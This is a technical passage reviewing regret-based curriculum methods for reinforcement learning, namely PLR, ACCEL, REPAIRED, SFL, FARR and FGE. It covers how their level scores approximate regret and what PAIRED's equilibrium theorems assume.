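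The rule has the advantage that both scores it compares tend to be recent. A level with an old score stays until the student has played it again and the program has updated its score. However, a slightly better level can replace a fairly good new one that the student has never trained on.

### Robust PLR: playing without learning

In plain PLR, the student learns from every episode, including those on new random levels. With a replay probability of 0.5, half of its training is therefore domain randomisation. Jiang and colleagues changed this in robust PLR, often written PLR⊥. The student still plays new levels so that the program can score them, but it learns only from replays.

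"Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design" argues for training the student only on replayed levels, because training on random levels can pull it towards a policy that does well on typical levels at the expense of its worst-case regret. The paper describes this change as counterintuitive, since it improves training by using less data.

Robust PLR also needs more environment steps than plain PLR. At a replay probability of 0.5, half of all episodes serve only to score levels. To compare the two versions after equal numbers of learning updates, Jiang and colleagues ran robust PLR for 500 million steps in the mazes and plain PLR for 250 million.

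The same paper replaced the original score with two alternatives meant to be closer to regret. One counts only the errors where the student did better than its value function predicted. The other is the gap between the highest return the student has achieved on the level and the return it now predicts. The researchers used the first in car racing and the second in mazes. In each domain, both versions of PLR used the same score, so the comparison isolates the effect of not learning from random levels.

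### Dual curriculum design and REPAIRED

PLR adapts faster than PAIRED but depends on a random generator for its levels, whereas PAIRED can create its own. Jiang and colleagues combined the two approaches in a framework called dual curriculum design, in which two adversaries choose levels for one student. A generator makes new levels, and a curator selects old ones for replay. A weighted coin flip determines which of them supplies the next level.

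In this framework, PLR combines a random generator with a curator that favours high scores. PAIRED has a generator that learns to raise regret, but no curator. Domain randomisation has a random generator and no curator. The framework also has room for a learned generator combined with a curator, and Jiang and colleagues filled it with REPAIRED (Replay-Enhanced PAIRED). The student and the antagonist each have their own level buffer, and each round of training goes as follows:

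1. The program flips the coin to choose between a new level and a replay.
2. For a new level, PAIRED's generator builds one and both agents play it. Neither of them learns from the episode, but the generator does, with the estimated regret as its reward.
3. For a replay, the program draws one level from the student's buffer and another from the antagonist's. Each agent plays its own level and learns from it.
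4. The program scores the levels and updates the two buffers.

During replay, the two agents are usually on different levels, so the difference between their returns doesn't measure either agent's regret. In the experiments, each buffer therefore used the gap between an agent's highest return on a level and its predicted return. PAIRED's estimate still trains the generator, so REPAIRED relies on two approximations of regret.

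The generator also trains less often, because it only learns when the coin flip selects a new level. In mazes with 25 wall placements, REPAIRED's levels became complex faster than PAIRED's at first, but PAIRED's later became more complex. Jiang and colleagues attribute REPAIRED's early lead to replay and its later slowdown to fewer generator updates.

They also compare stored levels to the past strategies of an opponent. Some game-playing systems, including one for StarCraft, train against their own earlier versions part of the time. In the two-level game described earlier, a buffer could hold both levels, and the student would then train on a mixture, as it does in equilibrium. But the replay formula does not ensure that the mixture has the equilibrium proportions, in which one of the levels is used only once in 101 episodes.

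### ACCEL: editing the levels that score well

PLR can only choose among levels that the random generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an extension, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which makes small changes to high-scoring levels and keeps the edited levels that also score well.

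ACCEL's idea of editing levels comes from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly make random changes to a population and select the best results. An earlier system, POET, evolved terrain for a two-legged walker in this way. It trained a population of agents and excluded terrain that was too easy or too hard by requiring a return between 50 and 300. ACCEL trains a single student and selects levels by their regret score, so nobody has to choose such limits for each new domain.

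In the maze domain, ACCEL works as follows:

1. The program generates some simple starting levels, which are rooms with a start and a goal but no inner walls, and puts them in the buffer.
2. It flips a weighted coin. With probability 0.2, it generates another simple level. The student plays this level without learning, and the program scores it and stores it if the score is high enough.
3. With probability 0.8, the program draws a level from the buffer using PLR's replay formula. The student plays it and learns from the episode.
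4. The program makes a copy of the replayed level and applies five random edits. An edit can add a wall, remove a wall or move the goal. If a new wall lands on the start or the goal, the program moves that start or goal to a random tile.
5. The student plays the edited copy without learning, and the program scores it.
6. The program updates the original level's score and stores the edited copy if its score is high enough.

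Like robust PLR, ACCEL never trains the student on a level the first time the student plays it, whether the level is random or edited. ACCEL's code also builds on the same software as robust PLR. Its score for a level counts only the errors where the student did better than predicted.

Editing adds relatively few environment steps to training. For every batch of episodes it learns from, the student in ACCEL also plays one batch on edited levels and a quarter of a batch on new ones, so it learns from about 44% of its episodes. In robust PLR with a replay probability of 0.5, the student learns from 50%. Over 20,000 learning updates in the mazes, ACCEL used 369 million steps, about 13% more than robust PLR's 327 million.

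The procedure needs a sensible way to make small changes to a level, and what counts as sensible depends on the domain. For the walker, eight numbers describe the terrain, including the range of stump heights and the width of gaps. Each edit raises or lowers one of these numbers by a fixed amount, such as 0.2 for stump height. In the maze version, moving the goal could also turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing level, which is why the method interests Abdel Sadek and colleagues in their work on goal misgeneralisation.

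### One maze through several edits

The table below tracks an invented maze early in training, scored by exact regret. The reward and step limit are the same as in the earlier maze examples.

| Level | What the edits changed | Best route | Student's play | Regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Nothing yet | 10 steps | 60 steps | 0.18 | Stored |
| Copy 1, from the empty room | Added four walls and moved the goal | 16 steps | 120 steps | 0.37 | Stored |
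| Copy 2, from copy 1 | Closed the last gap around the goal | None | Fails | 0 | Discarded |
| Copy 3, from copy 1 | Blocked the direct route, leaving a detour | 24 steps | Fails | 0.91 | Stored |

Copies 2 and 3 come from the same parent, but copy 2 is impossible and copy 3 is just beyond what the student can do. The program can separate them using only their scores. As the student learns to take detours, its regret on all the stored levels falls. The empty room and copy 1 drop down the ranking first, and edits to copy 3 become the most likely source of harder mazes.

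In a real run, however, ACCEL's score depends on the student sometimes doing better than it predicted, and the student always fails on copy 3. Copy 3 could therefore score close to zero, and ACCEL might discard it along with copy 2. ACCEL would be more likely to keep a version of the maze that the student occasionally solves.

Parker-Holder and colleagues traced one maze lineage to its 63rd generation and tested it on versions of the student saved after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates. All four versions could solve the maze at generation 27, but its score was highest for the earliest version, which therefore still had the most to learn from it. At generation 63, only the two latest versions achieved a high return. A sample of 20 levels and their ancestors showed a similar pattern. The earliest version could reliably solve only mazes with few walls and short routes, while the latest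 could solve almost all the mazes in the sample.

Levels in the same lineage can also require different behaviour. In one example from the paper, three edited versions of the same maze look alike from the starting position. In the first, the student can reach the goal by going up or left. In the second, the goal is on the left, and in the third, a wall blocks the left path. A student that memorises a route through one of these mazes will fail on another, so it has to learn to explore.

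### Why editing reaches levels that random sampling misses

Selection alone can make the training levels more complex. Jiang and colleagues found that the levels replayed by PLR had steadily longer routes as training went on, although the random generator never changed. Out of many thousands of random mazes, a few are hard by chance, and the buffer keeps them. In the 25-wall mazes, both versions of PLR reached the complexity of PAIRED's levels in a fraction of the learning steps.

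But hard mazes are very rare when they depend on many walls in the right places. Suppose a maze needs walls on ten particular tiles. Among random mazes with 25 walls on the 169 available tiles, fewer than one in a billion has walls on all ten. A program that samples each maze from scratch is no more likely to find one after finding a maze with nine of the ten walls.

Editing lets the program keep partial progress. Suppose that each of the ten walls raises the score when it appears, and that each edit adds a wall to a random tile. The first edit has a 10/169 chance of adding one of the ten. Once one is in place, the chance of adding another is 9/169, and so on. If the program keeps every gain and no later edit undoes one, it needs about 500 edits on average to place all ten, or 100 rounds of five edits.

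That calculation is idealised, since real edits also remove walls and move the goal. More importantly, it assumes that every intermediate maze scores high enough to stay in the buffer. Parker-Holder and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that regret varies smoothly with the level, so small edits to a high-regret level mostly produce other high-regret levels.

This is only partly true in mazes, where a single wall can seal off the goal and reduce regret from 0.91 to 0. This does little harm when it happens to one copy among many, because the program discards that copy and keeps the parent. The assumption matters more when a useful level is several edits away from any other high-scoring level. ACCEL is then unlikely to reach the useful level, because it discards the low-scoring levels in between.

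A control experiment supports the view that the improvement comes from editing itself. Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edited levels with the same number of extra random ones, and students trained this way solved clearly fewer test mazes. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an editor to make changes that raise the score. This editor did slightly worse than random edits in the mazes, although the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. Random edits are therefore a reasonable default there, and they avoid the difficult learning problem that PAIRED's generator faces.

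In the walker domain, editing solves a different problem. The random generator often produces hard levels, with high stumps and wide gaps, but many are too hard for a beginner. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that students facing such terrain may learn to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling. ACCEL starts with nearly flat ground and gradually makes it harder. In their experiments, starting with simple levels mattered more for the walker than for the mazes, where ACCEL also did well when it started with random levels.

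Editing can also narrow the range of levels in the buffer, because a successful level produces many similar descendants. In a small grid world with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared two versions of ACCEL. One had a buffer of 4,000 levels and added no new random levels during training, while the other had a buffer of 10,000 and drew new random levels 10% of the time. In the first version, a much larger share of the top-scoring levels descended from ten original levels, and the student did worse on test levels. Either the smaller buffer or the lack of new levels could be responsible, since both changed at once. The researchers expect that larger domains will need another way to keep levels varied.

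The following table compares the methods as the published experiments ran them.

| Method | Where new levels come from | What scores them | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | A fixed random distribution | Nothing | Every level |
| PAIRED | A generator trained to raise estimated regret | The antagonist's best return minus the student's mean return | Every generated level |
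| PLR | A random generator | The student's prediction errors, or its best past return minus its predicted return | New random levels and replayed levels |
| Robust PLR | A random generator | Errors where the student beat its prediction, or its best past return minus its predicted return | Replayed levels only |
| REPAIRED | PAIRED's generator | PAIRED's estimate for training the generator; each agent's best past return minus its predicted return for replay | Levels replayed from its own buffer |
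| ACCEL | Simple or random starting levels, and edits to replayed levels | Errors where the student beat its prediction | Replayed levels only, including edited levels once they are in the buffer |

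## How closely the scores track true regret

Replay methods train the student mostly on high-scoring levels, so they approximate minimax regret training only if those levels also have high regret. The usual scores all compare the student's results on a level with the predictions of its own value function. These scores can therefore track regret poorly when the student has never seen good play on a level, or when its predictions are poor.

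### Three formulas

Write V(oₜ) for the value function's prediction, at step t, of the return still to come. The one-step prediction error is

δₜ = Rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

where Rₜ is the reward at that step. A positive error means that the step went better than predicted. PPO implementations usually combine these errors into a longer-range one:

Aₜ = sum over k from t to T of (γλ)^(k−t) × δₖ

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the comparison reaches. With λ = 0, Aₜ is just the one-step error. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and Aₜ is the discounted return that the student actually collected from step t onwards, minus the prediction V(oₜ). The three scores for an episode are then:

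L1 value loss = average over t of |Aₜ|

Positive value loss (PVL) = average over t of max(Aₜ, 0)

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) = average over t of (R_max − V(oₜ))

R_max is the highest return the student has achieved on the level so far.

L1 value loss, the original PLR score, treats outcomes better and worse than predicted alike, which makes it useful for finding levels where the value function needs more training. Jiang and colleagues point out that it doesn't generally correspond to regret and can push the student towards policies whose returns vary a lot. PVL counts only outcomes that are better than predicted. When the student beats the prediction, better play is evidently possible, and the size of the difference gives a rough idea of how much better. Jiang and colleagues call this estimate highly biased because it depends on what the current policy achieves, and that policy may be poor.

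MaxMC is the closest of the three scores to the definition of regret. It uses R_max in place of the best achievable return and the value prediction in place of the student's expected return. Because R_max is the highest return seen so far, it doesn't fall if the policy later gets worse.

When rewards arrive during the episode, MaxMC wrongly includes rewards that the student has already collected, because R_max covers the whole episode but V(oₜ) covers only what remains of it. Jiang and colleagues avoided this in their dense-reward experiments by using only the prediction at the start of the episode. Mead and colleagues treat MaxMC as usable only where the reward comes at the final step, as in the maze.

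### Four levels, scored

Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1, with no discounting, and that the value function predicts the student's true success rate p until the outcome is known. A success is then 1 − p better than predicted, and a failure is p worse. With λ = 1, PVL averages p(1 − p) over many episodes, and L1 value loss averages twice that. MaxMC is 1 − p on any level the student has solved at least once.

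| Level | Best achievable return | Student's success rate | True regret | MaxMC | PVL | L1 value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze solved once in ten tries | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Solvable maze, never yet solved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flip level | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

On the coin-flip level, chance decides the outcome, so even the best policy wins only half the time. The student already plays as well as that policy.

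MaxMC equals the true regret for the maze that the student solves occasionally, and all three scores are correct for the sealed maze. But the solvable maze that the student has never solved has the highest regret of the four, and it gets the same score as the sealed maze. This error is serious for a minimax method because the objective depends only on the highest regret. Robust PLR and ACCEL are unlikely to keep such a maze for training, so the student can learn to solve it only by practicing on other levels. If the student solves it once by chance, MaxMC jumps from 0 to nearly 1.

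Overconfidence makes the problem worse. If the value function predicts 0.6 on a solvable maze that the student always fails, PVL is 0 and MaxMC is −0.6, which is lower than the 0 it gives a sealed maze where the student correctly predicts failure. L1 value loss has the weakest link to regret, but it is the only score that picks out the solvable maze. It gives it 0.6 because it also counts returns below the prediction. However, it would give a sealed maze the same score if the student were equally overconfident there. A student that confidently pursues a proxy goal could easily be overconfident in this way on a distinguishing level.

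The coin-flip level has the opposite problem, a high score with no regret. PVL and L1 value loss rank it above every other level in the table. More training won't lower its MaxMC score, because R_max stays at 1 and the correct prediction stays at 0.5.

### Scores and success rates in robot navigation

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot drives across an 11 × 11 metre map to a goal. The robot senses obstacles through laser distance readings, so it sees little of the map at once. The researchers ran their best student trained with PLR and MaxMC on random levels. They then assembled 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1, and replayed each one to compute its scores.

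"No Regrets" compared MaxMC and PVL scores with the success rate p and with learnability, defined as p(1 − p). Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its values were so scattered that levels the student had already mastered could score as high as useful ones.

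On a solvable level where only success matters, regret is 1 − p, so a good regret score should fall as the success rate p rises. In the paper's abstract, the researchers conclude that the approximations "do not correlate with regret but with success rate". This is a little stronger than their measurements support, because they didn't compute true regret for the 2,500 levels. The lowest band may also include unsolvable levels, which should get low scores, and these alone would produce some positive correlation with success rate. The analysis also covers only one trained student in one domain.

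Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees so little can't predict its return accurately. Mead and colleagues add that PVL and MaxMC both depend on the student getting good returns, so they give low scores to unsolvable levels but also favour levels that the student often solves.

JaxNav's rewards may also contribute. The robot gets 4 points for reaching the goal and 0.25 for each metre closer, and loses 0.01 per step, each of which lasts a tenth of a second. A robot that drives 8 metres straight to the goal at its top speed of 1 metre per second collects a net 1.2 points on the way. Those points count towards R_max but not towards the predictions made near the goal. MaxMC would therefore be positive on this level under Rutherford and colleagues' averaged formula, even if the student had mastered the level and predicted its returns perfectly.

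The contents of the buffers give a clearer picture than the correlations. The table shows averages over training in three runs per method.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
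| Levels selected by learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The student had already mastered the typical stored level, so its regret there was close to zero apart from any time lost on the way to the goal. The PLR buffers also held some levels that the student almost never solved. If every level had a success rate of 0.84, mean learnability would be about 0.13. A mean of 0.02 is possible only if the student solved most levels either nearly always or almost never.

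A few top-ranked levels get most of the replays, so an average over the whole buffer could be misleading. But Rutherford and colleagues found that learnability was also very low among the 50 highest-scoring levels, and that scores and learnability had no significant correlation within the buffers.

### Selecting levels by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues therefore dropped the value-based scores and measured success rates directly. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), works as follows in single-agent JaxNav:

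1. The program generates 5,000 random levels and runs the current student on each for 2,000 steps, without learning.
2. It computes the success rate p on each level and ranks the levels by p(1 − p).
3. It keeps the top 100 and trains the student on levels drawn from them for 50 updates.
4. It discards the set and starts again with new random levels.

The score multiplies p by 1 − p because p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement. ProCuRL, an earlier curriculum method, uses the same formula, which was derived for two simple learning settings where choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

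Each round uses 10 million steps for scoring and about 6.6 million for training. This much scoring would take too long in a slow simulator, but JaxNav runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor, and scoring requires no gradient calculations. A full run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for robust PLR.

SFL differs from PLR in more than its score, so Rutherford and colleagues also swapped the scores between methods. PLR and ACCEL did better with learnability than with MaxMC, and SFL did worse when it used PVL instead of learnability. Both results suggest that MaxMC and PVL are a large part of the problem.

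A variant of SFL called Perfect Regret used something close to true regret. It scored levels by 1 − p and sampled only levels whose goal the robot could reach. In single-agent JaxNav, it was the only method to match SFL on both the worst-case levels and hand-designed maps. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score did poorly because it favoured impossible ones. This is good evidence that the regret objective works when the estimate is accurate, at least in this domain, and that the main difficulty is telling hard levels from impossible ones.

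### Does learnability still approximate minimax regret?

On a solvable level with only success or failure, learnability equals regret times the student's success rate p. A level that the student solves 10% of the time and one that it solves 90% of the time both have a learnability of 0.09, but their regrets are 0.9 and 0.1. Learnability and regret rank levels in the same order when success rates are above one half, and in opposite orders when they are below it.

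This matters most at the end of training. Suppose a student always solves ordinary mazes and always fails one rare but solvable kind. Learnability is then 0 on every level, so the selection rule doesn't favour the rare mazes, even though the student's worst-case regret is 1. An adversary that maximised true regret would choose only the rare mazes. A student can therefore have zero learnability on every level and still be far from a minimax regret policy. Rutherford and colleagues present learnability as a better guide to what the student can learn next, not as an estimate of regret.

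Learnability has the same two biases as the older scores. It is 0 on a solvable level that the student has never solved, and it would give the coin-flip level the highest possible value. In the idealised table above, PVL and learnability both equal p(1 − p). SFL's practical advantage is that it obtains this number by counting successes, while PVL depends on a value function that may be badly wrong.

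The exact shape of the score matters less than one might expect. Rutherford and colleagues tried giving the same positive score to every level that the student sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and 0 to all others. This did worse than learnability but still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with millions of rule sets, so much of the gain seems to come from removing levels the student always or never solves. They also tried a linear score that they describe as an approximation of true regret, again set to 0 for levels never solved. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

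This form of learnability applies only to tasks that end in success or failure, and the experiments all used deterministic domains. For other rewards, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns on a level. In an environment with chance events, using variance would lead the program even more directly to select levels whose returns depend on luck, since returns on a level can vary widely even under the best possible policy.

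### Maximised Negative Advantage

Mead and colleagues still use regret but try to estimate it better. They observe that the student tends to do worse on hard levels than its value estimates predict, whereas PVL rewards levels where it does better. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), favours levels where the student reached a promising position and then did poorly from there.

It starts from a lower bound on regret. In a deterministic environment, some policy could repeat the student's first t moves and then continue as the student usually does from there. Its return would be the rewards up to that point plus the discounted value of the position. The best policy must do at least as well as the best of these, so if V is the true value function,

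Regret ≥ max over t of [discounted rewards before step t + γᵗV(sₜ)] − V(s₀)

Suppose a student's value is 0.5 at the start of a maze and 0.9 at a junction near the goal. In one episode, the student reaches the junction, then turns the wrong way and runs out of time. Ignoring discounting, a policy that went to that junction and then acted as the student usually does would earn 0.9 on average, so the student's regret is at least 0.4.

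A learned value function can overestimate, and a single overestimate can make the maximum too high, so Mead and colleagues make the comparison over stretches of different lengths. For a stretch of n steps starting at step t, the estimate is the best value along the way minus the value at the end, with rewards counted in both. They average these estimates over stretch lengths, with λ controlling the weight of longer stretches, and then over all starting steps.

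For the maze in the earlier table that the student solves once in ten tries, MNA over whole episodes is 0.09, the same as PVL. The two differ when the value function is wrong. If it predicts 0.6 instead of 0.1, PVL falls to 0.04, because the one success in ten episodes now exceeds the prediction by only 0.4. MaxMC falls from 0.9 to 0.4. MNA rises to 0.54, because nine episodes in ten end 0.6 below the prediction. The true regret is still 0.9, so MNA is much better at finding hard levels that look easy to the student.

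The score would also be high for impossible levels that look easy. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set it to 0 for any level the student has never solved. This correction brings back the old bias in full, because a solvable maze that the student has always failed scores 0 however promising its positions looked.

The researchers tested MNA in the usual mazes, in mazes with a key and a locked door, and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to storage locations. In most random mazes with a key, the agent can walk around the door, so levels that require the key are rare, but every key-maze test level requires it. The table shows the average share of hand-designed test levels solved, over 8 training runs. DEGen, the researchers' own level generator, builds each part of a level only when the student is about to see it, so it gets its reward in small pieces throughout the episode.

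| Method | Score | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| PLR | PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR | MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL | PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL | MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen | MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

In the key mazes, selecting levels by PVL was far worse than not selecting at all. PLR with PVL solved 3% of the test levels, while domain randomisation solved 52%. With MNA, PLR solved 84%. PAIRED, like PLR with PVL, did extremely poorly. Mead and colleagues explain that its antagonist trains on the same levels as the student, so neither agent learns to use the key and the estimated regret on key levels stays low.

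For ACCEL, the order reverses in Sokoban, where agents trained with MaxMC solved more than twice as many levels as those trained with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, but many of the solvable ones are probably hard. Mead and colleagues hypothesize that MaxMC may be the better choice when hard levels make up a large share of the levels with non-zero scores, but this doesn't give users a reliable way to pick a score for a new domain.

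A trained generator seems to be even more sensitive to the score than a replay buffer. With PVL or MaxMC as the generator's reward, DEGen did no better than domain randomisation and usually did worse. This may be because a trained generator searches for levels that exploit the score's errors.

Larger levels bring a separate difficulty, because a good score can't help if the random generator rarely produces a level worth selecting. When the training levels grew from 13 × 13 to 21 × 21 tiles, PLR with MNA solved 43% of the key test levels and ACCEL with MNA solved 31%, compared with 80% for DEGen. However, training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

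These results show that MNA often leads to better students, but they don't establish that it is closer to true regret. Mead and colleagues compared the scores by the solve rates of the students trained with them, not by their agreement with exact regret. A score could produce a good curriculum for reasons other than closeness to regret, as learnability does.

### Training a separate policy for each level

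A more direct way to estimate the best achievable return is to train a fresh policy on the level and measure its return. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) do this in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, with a method called FARR. For each level the adversary may choose, they train an evaluator policy on that level alone, using the same settings as the student. This can give an accurate regret estimate for a level the student has never solved, provided the evaluator solves it.

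FARR uses the evaluators to determine which levels are feasible, not to maximise regret. It calls a level feasible if the evaluator's return reaches a threshold λ (unrelated to the λ in the score formulas) and heavily penalises the adversary for choosing an infeasible one. Among feasible levels, the adversary tries to lower the student's return, so the objective is Wald's maximin rule restricted to feasible levels.

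Lanier and colleagues compared this objective with minimax regret, using the same kind of evaluators for both. One test domain, Lava World, is a small platform surrounded by lava. The goal is invisible and may itself be in the lava. The student loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps. If it enters the lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. With λ = −10, every goal in the lava counts as infeasible.

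The return-minimising adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the student learned to jump in immediately. The regret-maximising adversary mostly chose goals on the platform but still chose some in the lava. Regret is positive on those lava levels because a student that searches the platform for all 20 steps loses 20 points, while one that jumps in at once loses only 15. Maximising an accurate regret estimate avoids impossible levels only if every policy does about equally badly on them, and here the policies differ by 5 points.

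FARR achieved the best worst-case return over feasible goals. It also did well on three simulated robots subject to random horizontal forces, where domain randomisation and regret were competitive only for some values of λ. However, FARR optimises worst-case return on feasible levels, while minimax regret training minimises worst-case regret, so these results don't show that regret training fails at its own objective.

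This approach takes too much compute for most UED problems. The adversary in the robot experiments controls only two numbers, which set the distribution of the forces. Lanier and colleagues divided the range of each number into 11 values and trained 7 policies for every combination to find out which settings were truly feasible, or 847 training runs per robot. The same check on a buffer of 4,000 mazes would take 28,000 runs, at 7 per maze. During training, FARR adds a few randomly chosen settings per round, with one evaluator each, and the researchers list the lack of a direct search for bad levels as a limitation. An evaluator trained from scratch may also fail on a hard maze that gives no reward before the goal, and FARR would then wrongly reject the maze as infeasible.

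### Learning which levels are feasible

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) replaces the separate evaluators with one classifier. Its tasks require a system, such as a car or an aircraft, to stay out of unsafe states. The return is 0 if the system stays safe and −1 if it fails. Regret is therefore 1 if the student fails on a feasible level, meaning one where some policy could stay safe, and 0 otherwise. Knowing whether a level is feasible is enough to compute its regret from the student's result.

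With deterministic dynamics, one safe episode proves that a level is feasible, but a failure doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because a better policy might have succeeded. To account for this, So and colleagues train the classifier on a mixture of examples. A fraction α comes from levels where some earlier policy stayed safe, all labelled feasible. The rest come from the current student's episodes, labelled by their outcomes.

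An ideal classifier trained this way gives every infeasible level a probability of 0, since no example labels one feasible. Past successes also continue to affect its output. If a level appears equally often in both sources and α = 0.9, the ideal output is at least 0.9 even if the current student always fails there. MaxMC similarly keeps the best past return, but a network can also generalize to similar levels.

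The classifier still can't separate an impossible level from a feasible one that no policy has ever made safe. Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), the method from So and colleagues, therefore samples some training levels from the region that the classifier marks as infeasible. Others come from a rehearsal buffer of apparently feasible levels where the student is likely to fail, and from the original distribution. FGE thus spends part of its training on levels that PVL, MaxMC, learnability and MNA would all score at 0, including some that really are impossible.

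In one task, a hopping robot can start above a small gap between two platforms, where it needs a difficult recovery move to avoid falling through. By the middle of training, FGE drew a third of its samples from starts over the gap, and by the end the student could handle them. PAIRED, FARR, ACCEL and SFL did not concentrate their samples there nearly as well. FGE had the highest safety rates across the tasks. In a driving task, removing the exploration samples reduced the number of hard levels FGE could make safe.

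So et al. attribute the weakness of the UED methods largely to errors in regret approximation, citing Rutherford et al. rather than measuring regret themselves. FGE's result is consistent with this explanation, because FGE deliberately trains on never-solved levels, which the other methods omit. But FGE also has a rehearsal buffer and was designed for this type of task, so the comparison can't isolate regret errors as the cause.

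### What it takes to check a score

Any direct check needs the best achievable return, which each of these studies obtained by using a special feature of its domain. In JaxNav, the researchers could test whether a path to the goal existed. In FARR's robot experiments, the adversary's choices were few enough to cover with a grid of training runs. So and colleagues counted a level as feasible if any method they compared made it safe, which excluded feasible levels on which they all failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an exact solver in simple mazes with cheese or chests, so they could compare training on true regret with training on estimates.

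Even when exact regret is available, a score could correlate well with it across thousands of levels and still miss a small group on which the student always fails. Comparing the true regret of the top-scoring levels with the highest true regret in the sample would be a more relevant test than correlation.

Researchers have studied the effect of luck on the scores much less than the effect of unsolved levels. The mazes, JaxNav and the avoidance tasks all have deterministic dynamics, so none of them has a level like the coin-flip one. Tasks with chance events are common outside these benchmarks, and in such tasks even an optimal student could keep replaying levels it has nothing left to learn from.

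## What the equilibrium theorems prove and assume

Even exact regret scores for every level would not guarantee that an algorithm ends up with a minimax regret policy. To explain why it should, researchers rely on theorems about Nash equilibria, which cover PAIRED, PLR, robust PLR, REPAIRED and ACCEL. According to each theorem, if the players are in equilibrium, the student's policy is a minimax regret policy or close to one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. The proofs are short and make clear what each theorem requires of the adversary and the student.

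### PAIRED's main theorem

PAIRED has three players, but Dennis and colleagues prove their theorem by merging the antagonist and the adversary into one. The merged player chooses a level and a policy for playing it. Its payoff is the antagonist's return minus the student's, so it gains exactly what the student loses.

The theorem has two conditions. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them gains by changing its own strategy alone. The antagonist and the adversary must also be a joint best response to the student, meaning that they couldn't gain even by changing both of their strategies at once. The student's policy is then a minimax regret policy. To see why, let v be the student's regret at equilibrium:

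1. The merged player is already doing as well as it can, so no combination of level and antagonist policy gives the student a regret above v. The student's worst-case regret is therefore v.
2. The student is also doing as well as it can, so any other student policy would have a regret of at least v against the same opponents. The worst-case regret of that other policy is therefore at least v too.

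No policy can have a lower worst-case regret than the student's, which is what the theorem claims.

The regret in step 1 is true regret only if the antagonist's possible policies include the best one for every level. If the antagonist is a small neural network, the theorem covers regret relative to the best policy a network of that size can represent.

Dennis and colleagues use the minimax theorem in their proof, but the two steps above don't need it. The theorem matters for whether an equilibrium exists. It guarantees one only if the players can randomise.

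### Equilibria without coordination

The joint condition is essential. For example, suppose a domain has two solvable levels, where success earns 1 and failure earns 0. The student and the antagonist both solve level 1 and fail level 2, and the adversary always chooses level 1.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 1 | 1 |
| Student's return | 1 | 0 |
| Antagonist's return | 1 | 0 |
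| Adversary's reward for choosing it | 0 | 0 |
| Student's true regret | 0 | 1 |

The players are in a Nash equilibrium because none of them gains by changing its strategy alone. The two agents already earn the maximum on the only level they play. If the adversary switched to level 2, both agents would fail and the adversary's reward would still be 0. Yet the student's worst-case regret is 1, while a policy that solved both levels would have a worst-case regret of 0. The adversary and the antagonist could raise their shared payoff to 1 only if the adversary switched to level 2 and the antagonist learned to solve it at the same time.

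Adding an unsolvable level allows an even worse equilibrium. If the adversary always seals off the goal, both agents earn 0 whatever they do. Two agents that fail every solvable maze are then in equilibrium with the adversary, because it would gain nothing by switching to a solvable maze.

A lucky success by the antagonist can break these ties during training. PAIRED's regret estimate uses the antagonist's best attempt, so a single success on level 2 would reward the adversary for choosing it. This helps with levels that an unskilled agent sometimes solves by accident, but not with levels that require a long sequence of correct moves.

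Dennis and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem that doesn't require coordination. In any Nash equilibrium, the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The student could copy the antagonist, so at equilibrium the antagonist can't outperform the student on the levels the adversary chooses. Those are the levels where the antagonist's lead is largest, so it can't outperform the student on any other level.

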